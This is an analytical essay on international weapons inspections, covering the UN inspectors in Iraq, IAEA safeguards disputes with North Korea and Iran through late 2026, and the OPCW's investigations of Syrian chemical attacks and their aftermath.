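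In January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By 7 March he was reporting more active cooperation and estimated that the main remaining questions would take months to settle. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991. In the years after the invasion, American forces recovered about 5,000 chemical munitions, but these were left over from the 1980s.

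### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors with so little to hide

Iraq obstructed the inspectors partly because it had things to hide, especially before August 1995. It was concealing documents, a past biological programme and evidence that it had lied. It is less clear why the obstruction continued afterwards.

Sanctions gave Saddam little reason to disclose what Iraq had concealed. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) argues that new revelations made sanctions relief less likely because they showed how much Iraq had hidden, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The United States made the problem worse in March 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that disarmament alone should end the sanctions, which undercut the bargain in resolution 687.

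Saddam may also have wanted Iran to think that he still had chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group traces his belief in their value to the 1980–1988 war with Iran, and he told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had feared exposing Iraq's weakness to Iran more than the American response. But such a bluff is hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated public claims that it had disarmed.

Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety explains more of the pattern. Most of the worst confrontations after 1995 took place at palaces, security offices and party buildings. The IAEA, which had less interest in such places, reported far less trouble. Inspectors who were turned away could not tell whether the guards were protecting weapons files or the president's travel plans.

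Saddam's officials kept behaving as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar summary. Braut-Hegghammer attributes part of the problem to his difficulty in controlling subordinates. The officials had also spent four years deceiving inspectors under threat of severe punishment, so they were unlikely to become candid immediately.

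Western analysts treated Iraq's behaviour as evidence of weapons, with some justification, because Iraq had often lied. A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), criticised the agency's analysts for failing to consider how events looked from inside a paranoid dictatorship. Time quotes its finding that "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards openness had seemed to confirm that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Handing over the chicken-farm papers, for instance, proved that Iraq had been withholding documents, and UNSCOM concluded that there must be more.

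Analysts also tended to assume that Iraq still had any weapons material it could not account for, such as a batch of nerve agent, and that the material remained usable. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that they failed to allow for the decay of old stocks and may have wrongly assumed that production would keep growing despite inspections. It finds that their assessments of the nuclear and missile programmes before 2002 were generally accurate, but that they overestimated the chemical and biological programmes. Iraq had destroyed the most evidence about those two programmes, so after secretly destroying weapons in 1991 it could not prove that it had disarmed.

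## North Korea and Iran: nuclear inspectors shut out

UNSCOM had to reconstruct Iraq's past weapons holdings from incomplete records and the statements of officials who had lied to it. The IAEA tries to avoid that problem by checking a country's nuclear material often enough to always have a recent count. North Korea and Iran both interrupted these checks, and the IAEA may never be able to fill some of the resulting gaps in its records on each country.

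### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's name for its system of checks. Each country declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Plant operators keep a stock account, which inspectors test with a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

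If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 550. If the measured total is 548, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because uranium sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. Inspectors weigh containers, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

The IAEA worries most about material that a country could quickly turn into a bomb. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for a weapon. The agency calls 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. The figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Inspectors aim to check highly enriched uranium about once a month unless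 it has been in a reactor.

If inspectors lose access to a working enrichment plant for six months, only the operator can tell them how much uranium went in and came out during that time. An operator who diverted some can adjust those figures so that they balance. Inspectors then have to look for physical traces that contradict the records, and those traces may not survive.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

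North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Americium slowly builds up in purified plutonium, so the amount present shows roughly when the plutonium was purified. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly left over from separating it. North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it had declared, but inspectors could not tell whether the excess was grams or kilograms.

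American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores. Samples from them might have settled the question. In February 1993 Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, asked for a special inspection, the agency's procedure for visiting places a country has not declared. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

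North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty that June. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they wanted to measure. From those measurements, inspectors could have determined how long the rods had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. After workers mixed up the rods, inspectors could not recover that history on any later visit.

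An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the complex under IAEA monitoring but postponed the question of the waste sites. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

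The IAEA has since relied largely on satellite images, which can show steam, cooling water and new construction. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Yongbyon. Satellites could not photograph the centrifuges because they were inside a building.

The accounting worked in 1992, since inspectors found the mismatch within months of their first visit. But the agency could not force its way into the waste stores, and the Security Council would not do so on its behalf.

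### The Iran deal's commission and its way round the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which asked the IAEA's director general to monitor Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted and to report to the Board and the Council in parallel (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

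The parties set up a Joint Commission of eight members, one for each party. It normally decided by consensus, but the negotiators made an exception for disputes about access, so that Iran could not do what North Korea had done in 1993. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work somewhere, it would give Iran its reasons and ask for access. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on a visit or on some other way of settling the concern. If they failed, the commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by at least five votes. Iran then had 3 days to carry it out, which made 24 days in all. The United States, the three European states and the EU had the five votes needed to outvote Iran, Russia and China.

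Critics objected that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up. Later sampling suggests that hiding uranium would have been difficult. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, recounts in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that inspectors who took samples at three sites in 2019 and 2020 found traces of nuclear work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. Computer modelling or explosives tests without uranium would leave much less for inspectors to find. The parties never used the 24-day procedure. When Iran refused access to two of the sites in early 2020, the IAEA pursued the matter directly and got in about seven months later. By then the United States had left the deal, and the remaining Western members no longer had the five votes needed.

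The deal's other safeguard, known as snapback, stopped Russia or China from using a veto to protect Iran from UN sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. One state could therefore restore the sanctions without support from the others. This power expired on 18 October 2025.

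President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The commission's rules could not make up for the loss of the member whose sanctions relief mattered most to Iran. From 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but almost all the other Council members said that it had given up the right by leaving the deal.

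### Iran reduces access, 2021 to 2025

In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring it had accepted under the deal and stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Iran left some cameras running but withheld the recordings. It said it would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions, but the IAEA never received them.

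Iran went further in June 2022. After the Board criticised it for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. The agency could still visit the enrichment plants and check the uranium there, but it lost its record of how many centrifuges Iran was making. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its director general, Rafael Grossi, dates the loss of access to the centrifuge workshops to February 2021. Iran could have built centrifuges for a secret plant since then, and inspectors returning to the workshops would struggle to rule this out.

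In September 2023 Iran barred several inspectors, about a third of the IAEA's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. Iran's safeguards agreement lets it reject individual inspectors, so the move was probably within its formal rights, though IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi condemned it as disproportionate. The agency lost people who knew the plants and could have noticed small changes.

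Even so, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025. Rauf puts the work at more than 1,000 person-days a year. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, because Iran had cooperated poorly since 2019 over undeclared material and activities, most of them decades old. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning.

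Iran had already reduced inspectors' access, which made the plant harder to track. Under the rule that most countries apply, a government must send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In 2021 Iran went back to an older version of the rule, which normally allowed it to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA regards the newer rule as binding on Iran and says Iran cannot drop it on its own. If Iran had followed the newer rule, inspectors might have visited during construction and would at least have known where the plant was.

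### What inspectors would find if they returned

When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency worked out the other 8 from the plants' operating records. The full amount contains at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. An ordinary weapon design would require further enrichment, but getting from natural uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the effort.

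Rauf says the whole stock could fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. The IAEA has a list of the tagged cylinders from late May and early June 2025. As the attack began, Iran told the agency that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material but did not explain them, so it may have moved cylinders before the bombing.

If Iran readmitted the inspectors and showed them 16 cylinders with their tags intact, they would weigh each one, measure its enrichment and compare the results with the old list. If everything matched, they would have accounted for that stock, even though they could not say where it had been during the missing months. They would still have to count the 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, since Iran could have fed some of it into hidden centrifuges to make more of the highly enriched material.

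Suppose Iran presents only 14 cylinders and says that bombs destroyed the other two. At an average of about 28 kilograms each, the missing cylinders would have held 55 kilograms of uranium, with more than enough uranium-235 for one significant quantity. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound in the cylinders, reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a toxic residue. Samples of the rubble might confirm that enriched uranium had escaped there, but they would not reliably show how much. If the bombing had dispersed the whole stock and inspectors could estimate the quantity to within 10 per cent, the error could still be as much as 44 kilograms, slightly over a significant quantity. Iran could be telling the truth and be unable to prove it, much as Iraq could not prove what it had destroyed in 1991.

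The Isfahan plant poses a different problem because inspectors never saw it and have no list to compare it with. If they entered and found an empty hall, they could look for uranium dust and check the wiring, but they could not easily tell how many centrifuges had stood there.

Rauf proposes that IAEA teams help Iran recover the material, sort it by enrichment and rebuild the accounts for each area. He warns of unexploded bombs, chemical and radioactive contamination, and records buried with the equipment. Syria's case is somewhat encouraging, although progress there took a change of government. The former government hid a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and for years it refused to answer the agency's questions. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the new government has given the IAEA accounts and design information for the reactor, a fuel plant and a storage site, which let the agency establish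 what its predecessor should have declared.

### Two wars and a cancelled agreement

The United States joined the attack on 22 June 2025 and bombed three nuclear facilities. The fighting stopped two days later, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. After that, requests for access went to the country's Supreme National Security Council.

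France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August, less than two months before the mechanism expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the declared facilities. Grossi called the agreement an "important step in the right direction", with the difficult work of carrying it out still ahead (IAEA, 2025). The agreement set no timetable for a report on the bombed sites, and the Europeans did not think it was enough.

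On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes in the Security Council. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September. Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had not properly followed the deal's dispute procedure, but they could not veto it.

Snapback had therefore restored sanctions as designed, but it did not get inspectors back into the bombed plants. The threat of sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain only until they returned, and the October deadline pushed the Europeans to reimpose them while they still could. Iran did let inspectors into many undamaged facilities that autumn. On 20 November the Board asked for detailed reports on the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

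Satellite images in early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to visit the tunnels and the new enrichment plant. Iran replied only that both had been under attack. The agency offered to examine the plant's design at the site or in an office in Tehran, but Iran arranged neither.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. Its inspectors returned in the first days of June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Later that month Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But inspectors did not enter any declared facility between then and the Board's September meeting,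 according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

At that meeting the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, as its statute had required since the finding of June 2025. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the same four governments said the Board had repeatedly postponed the report to give Iran time to cooperate, and argued that this patience had achieved nothing. That is true at the bombed sites, but the postponement was a poor test of patience because two countries from among the four and their allies were bombing or threatening Iran for part of that time.

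The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* names Russia, China and Niger as the opponents. Iran could not block the vote, whereas Russia had blocked the OSCE's, but permanent members could still veto action in the Security Council. In *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, did not expect Russia or China to support new penalties. Since snapback had already restored the old sanctions, the referral added little beyond formal condemnation.

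By 13 November the IAEA had no information on the bombed plants or the uranium they had held. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran had admitted inspectors to Bushehr twice in three months. Grossi told the Board the following week that those were the only inspections of the quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Checking Bushehr is useful, but the plant does not enrich uranium. Rauf attributes the 2025 visits there to Russia, whose nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran required them.

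### Unverified uranium is not proof of diversion

The IAEA's November report stated that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material. This means that inspectors could not rule out diversion, not that they had found signs of Iran taking uranium for a bomb.

Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows the IAEA's Board to report Iran when the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place. The Board does not have to prove that uranium has gone missing. If it did, a state that shuts out inspectors could avoid a referral by hiding the evidence. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board repeated that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

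Before the second war, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the 60 per cent uranium had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In July 2026 Grossi said he thought the stocks were still at Iran's nuclear facilities (Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). In November he told reporters that the agency could not say where the uranium was or what had happened to it (La Unión's *Irán volvió a amenazar al argentino Rafael Grossi*). These statements are compatible, because he can think the cylinders are probably still in the tunnels without being able to certify it.

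The traffic at Isfahan is weak evidence either way. Vehicles might have been removing cylinders, but they might also have been clearing rubble or strengthening the entrances against another attack. Satellites can spot a new tunnel or a convoy, but they might miss cylinders of this size, which would fit into an ordinary van. The agency can therefore infer little about whether a diversion occurred from not having seen one.

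The Board's noncompliance finding of June 2025 concerned other material and other places, so it does not fill this gap. Rauf notes that shortly before the attacks the IAEA had found no credible indication of a current, organised weapons programme in Iran. The agency was troubled by former senior officials' statements that Iran had everything it needed to make a weapon, and it found Iran's explanations for the old uranium traces technically implausible. Iran's record gives the agency good grounds for suspicion, but the missing count adds to the uncertainty without providing new evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

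### Iran's case and the agency's reply

Iran's strongest complaint is that two nuclear-armed states, the United States (an NPT member) and Israel (which has never joined), bombed facilities that were under inspection. The IAEA's General Conference has passed resolutions calling armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law and the agency's statute. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He is right that the attacks ended the near-daily visits in June 2025, but Iran had already removed cameras in 2022 and barred inspectors in 2023.

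Both campaigns also began the day after an IAEA finding. Israel attacked after the Board's resolution of June 2025, and the second war followed Grossi's report of 27 February 2026. Attacks on that scale take weeks to prepare, so the findings probably did not trigger them. But Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover, and the timing makes that accusation credible in Tehran.

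Iranian officials also suspect that inspection data helps the United States choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, complains that Washington has access to the inspectors' information and that nobody can guarantee it won't guide another attack. Iran has offered no public proof that inspectors passed on secrets, but it can point to UNSCOM, through which American agencies spied on Iraq. The United States also learns a good deal without spying, because it sits on the Board, which receives regular reports on how much uranium Iran has and where. Before the attacks, it was reasonable for Iran to accept this disclosure in return for international confidence, but a government expecting more air strikes has reason to reconsider telling the Board where its surviving uranium is.

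The United States made this worse in the autumn of 2026 by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it could tempt IAEA inspectors into spying. In a letter on 12 November, Grossi promised that the agency would try to protect confidential information. He can restrict access to documents and discipline inspectors who leak them, but he cannot stop the United States from offering money.

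Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and conflicted with its essential security. It repeated the point in September, as the Board prepared to refer Iran (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026)). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

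The IAEA replies that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. It accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says that no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed plants and that they could return at short notice.

The agency has the stronger legal case, though not on every point. International law excuses a state when an irresistible force makes performance materially impossible, which would cover keeping inspectors away from a site during an air raid. The excuse does not apply when an obligation has only become more dangerous or costly to meet. Iran could have sent a written account of its uranium without anyone entering a tunnel. In June 2026 it admitted inspectors to Bushehr, although strikes that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. It kept them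 out of the other undamaged facilities, some of which they had visited the previous autumn. The agency's demand for the exact location of the Isfahan plant is the hardest to reconcile with Iran's security, since a truthful answer might lead to another bombing.

In November, Hürriyet Daily News reports, Grossi urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return and eventually restore normal safeguards. The agency's earlier offer to study the Isfahan plant's design in Tehran would fit such a plan. Iran could also readmit inspectors to the other undamaged facilities before discussing the tunnels. These steps would put inspectors back in the country and let both sides test the promises about confidentiality, although they would not immediately locate the 60 per cent uranium. Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances" but did not rule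 out all cooperation.

Iran's position has since hardened. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of threatened sites while refusing to condemn the attacks on them (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but Tehran wants him to condemn these attacks outright. Eslami also said Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors everywhere once the danger had passed, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.

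Others in Tehran want to end inspections for good. The article *باید پای گروسی را از برنامه هستهای ایران کوتاه کنیم* in the hardline daily Kayhan reports that members of parliament have registered an urgent bill for automatic withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Withdrawal would end the safeguards agreement on which the IAEA bases its demand to see the uranium.

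## Syria: chemical weapons findings made without access

A chemical attack is easier to investigate from a distance than Iran's enriched uranium, which the IAEA cannot locate without on-site inspections. An attack leaves casualties, bomb fragments and contaminated soil, and in Syria much of this evidence was in territory the government did not control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could therefore blame the Syrian air force for several attacks before the team that assigned responsibility had entered the country. After the government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors in, and they could check some of the OPCW's earlier suspicions in person.

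### An inspectorate whose members can vote

The OPCW carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Members declare any they have, along with the plants that made them, and destroy both while OPCW inspectors watch. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* describes the yearly Conference of the States Parties, which includes all 193 members, as the principal organ. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the work between sessions.

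The OPCW's Conference and Executive Council both look for consensus first. If they cannot find it, they can decide a matter of substance by a two-thirds majority. The Conference counts only the votes for and against, but the Council needs two-thirds of its whole membership, so abstaining there has the same effect as voting no. No member has a veto, so Russia needs allies to block a decision at the OPCW, whereas it could end the OSCE's mission in Ukraine by itself.

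### What Syria declared and what it left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It did so to avert threatened air strikes, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Later that month the UN Security Council ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site or person they thought important.

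Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried them out of the country in 2014 to be destroyed. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But this didn't show that the declaration was complete, and the OPCW soon doubted that it was.

A separate OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and what Syrian officials said. From 2014 it raised 26 issues with the government. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that only seven had been resolved by May 2026, and that the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. As in Iraq, such gaps justified suspicion but did not reliably show how much the government was hiding.

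Syria usually cooperated in part. It answered questions incompletely and amended its declaration when inspectors found something inconsistent with it. From 2021 it withheld a visa from the declaration team's lead technical expert, and for a time the OPCW would not send the rest of the team without him. No member state demanded a challenge inspection, although the convention provides for one.

Delay harmed the investigation most at Douma, a town near Damascus where an attack on 7 April 2018 killed 43 people. OPCW fact-finders reached the capital a week later, but Syria and Russia, whose forces were taking over the town, said it was not yet safe to enter. A UN security team that went in first came under fire. The fact-finders entered on 21 April, after residents had buried the dead. The security problem was real, but the delay prevented the investigators from examining the bodies and left the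 site under the control of one of the suspects.

### A veto in New York and a vote in The Hague

The fact-finding mission that went to Douma investigated whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but did not identify who. From 2015, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had a Security Council mandate to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. It attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group.

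Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation's mandate in October and November 2017, and the investigation closed. Russia had complained, among other things, that the investigators did not visit Khan Shaykhun, where sarin had killed scores of people that April. The investigators had judged the journey too dangerous and thought they had enough evidence without going.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Its new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. The team could examine only attacks that the fact-finding mission had already found to be actual or likely chemical attacks and that the joint investigation had not resolved. Syria did not recognise the team and refused to let it into the country.

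### How investigators reconstructed the Ltamenah attacks

The team started with three of the 33 attacks it could choose from, all in one week of March 2017 at Ltamenah, a rebel-held village about 24 kilometres from the city of Hama. Its first report, OPCW (2020), finds that Syrian Su-22 jets from Shayrat airbase dropped bombs containing sarin, a nerve agent, on 24 and 30 March. On 25 March a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the village hospital. The three attacks affected at least 106 people.

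Investigators began with competing explanations. Someone might have carried a chemical weapon into the village and set it off, dropped one from an aircraft, or fired one from the ground. Alternatively, someone may have contaminated the site after a conventional bombing to incriminate the government. Syria and its allies favoured this last explanation, so the team needed evidence that could distinguish it from the others.

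The new team first had to establish what had been released in the sarin attacks. The fact-finding mission had gathered medical evidence and samples, and the team asked OPCW-designated laboratories to analyse them further. Since OPCW staff had not taken the soil samples on site themselves, the team had to trace each sample's chain of custody, the record of who had held it and when. It examined custody before and after the sample reached the OPCW separately. Sealed packages and controlled shipments make the later period easy to document, but the record of the earlier period depends on the people who collected the sample, often in an area under bombardment. That earlier period is the weakest part of an investigation conducted from outside.

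Next the team investigated how the sarin had been delivered. It interviewed 20 people, including witnesses and people affected by the attacks, and compared their accounts with weather records, videos and satellite images. Weapons specialists examined fragments from the site and identified an M4000 aerial bomb. The team could then use flight data and reports from spotters, who watched for aircraft to warn residents, to check whether a plane able to carry such a bomb had been overhead at the right time. An independent flight record would be unlikely to match a witness's false or mistaken account of a jet.

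Chemical analysis provided evidence about who had made the sarin. Syria prepared a precursor in bulk and turned it into sarin shortly before use, and impurities from the precursor remain in the finished agent. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that the team found a key component linking the Ltamenah sarin to sarin produced by the government. Although the OPCW considered Syria's declaration incomplete, investigators could make the comparison because Syria had handed over its declared precursor in 2014, when inspectors could sample it.

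The team judged that government responsibility was the only conclusion it could reasonably draw from the evidence as a whole, although no single item proved it. A rebel group might conceivably have stolen some government sarin, and a jet might have dropped an ordinary bomb, but to stage the attacks someone would have needed sarin with the government's chemical signature and pieces of the right bomb, and would have had to use them just as a suitable government jet flew over.

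The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", meaning enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved. The International Criminal Court requires a similar standard to issue an arrest warrant, but a much higher one to convict. The team could not say with the necessary certainty who had given the orders, though it thought attacks of this kind would need approval at the highest levels of the armed forces. It left the formal noncompliance finding to the OPCW's member states.

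The OPCW team deliberately drew no conclusion from Syria's refusal to cooperate or from reports that people had threatened witnesses. But it did depend on what others chose to give it. Sixteen governments supplied information or help, and outsiders cannot check all of it because some remains confidential.

### Objections from Syria, Russia and former OPCW staff

Syria denied every attack. When the team blamed Syria in its second report for dropping chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018, the foreign ministry called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The team repeatedly asked what Syria's own investigations had found and offered to meet Syrian officials at a place of their choosing, but the officials did not take up the offer.

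Russia objected mainly to the team's existence, arguing that only the Security Council could assign responsibility and that the 2018 vote had turned a technical body into a court. A similar letter, circulated by the United Nations (2020), says that Western countries imposed the team against the convention's consensus principle and calls its first conclusions "entirely predictable".

The complaint about consensus is weak, because the convention allows a vote when consensus fails. The convention also requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report information that might identify the weapon's origin, which is close to asking them who used it. The team's fourth investigation counts against the complaint about predictability, because it blamed Islamic State for a 2015 attack on the town of Marea. Russia had a stronger argument that a team with no access to the country would hear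 more from the government's opponents than from its supporters, though Syria could have corrected that at any time by admitting the team.

The dissent over Douma was more awkward for the OPCW because it came from its own staff. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two months later an internal assessment leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, thought it more likely that the two gas cylinders had been placed by hand than that they had fallen from the air. A second inspector complained that managers had removed doubts about the chemistry and the victims' symptoms from an earlier draft of the mission's report.

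The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leak and published the outcome in February 2020. It said that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had given it only limited help, and that the other inspector had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. It said both had worked from incomplete information. These are reasons the two men might have been wrong, but they do not by themselves rebut an engineering calculation. Publishing the competing calculations side by side would have done more to settle the matter.

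The attribution team later examined Douma again and in January 2023 found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped both cylinders, as Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023) reports. A second examination is stronger evidence than a defence of the first would be, although the same organisation conducted both. The dispute has lasted partly because the delay in April 2018 left gaps in the evidence that later analysis could not fill.

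### Suspending a member's rights

In July 2020 the Executive Council responded to the Ltamenah report by giving Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used there, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues with its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. Declaring where the weapons came from would have meant admitting to attacks it denied.

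The Conference suspended several of Syria's rights in April 2021. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in either body. It remained a member, and its obligations to the OPCW did not change. Newsday reported that no member had received this penalty before.

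The suspension had little visible effect on President Bashar al-Assad. Syria stood to lose only one vote out of 193, whereas answering the questions might have exposed its officials to prosecution. Expulsion would have been worse, because it might have freed Syria from the duties inspectors were trying to enforce.

The penalty became more useful after Assad lost power, because the new government wanted Syria's rights back. Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete all three measures before regaining them, and by May 2026 it had completed none. But in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference had already authorised the Council to restore the rights without waiting for all three, in the light of "any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent.

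The OPCW's Council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026. Qatar proposed the decision, 66 other states co-sponsored it and the Council adopted it by consensus (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The OPCW cited a "change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The decision was sensible because the officials whose conduct had led to the punishment were no longer in power and their successors were opening sites, but it gave up some leverage while 19 issues remained unresolved.

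### What inspectors found after the government fell

Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, flew to Damascus in February 2025. He called the visit "a reset" after eleven years of obstruction, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Syria's new president promised unrestricted access, and teams began visiting sites the next month. The OPCW also started a complete inventory of the old programme instead of relying on the 2013 declaration.

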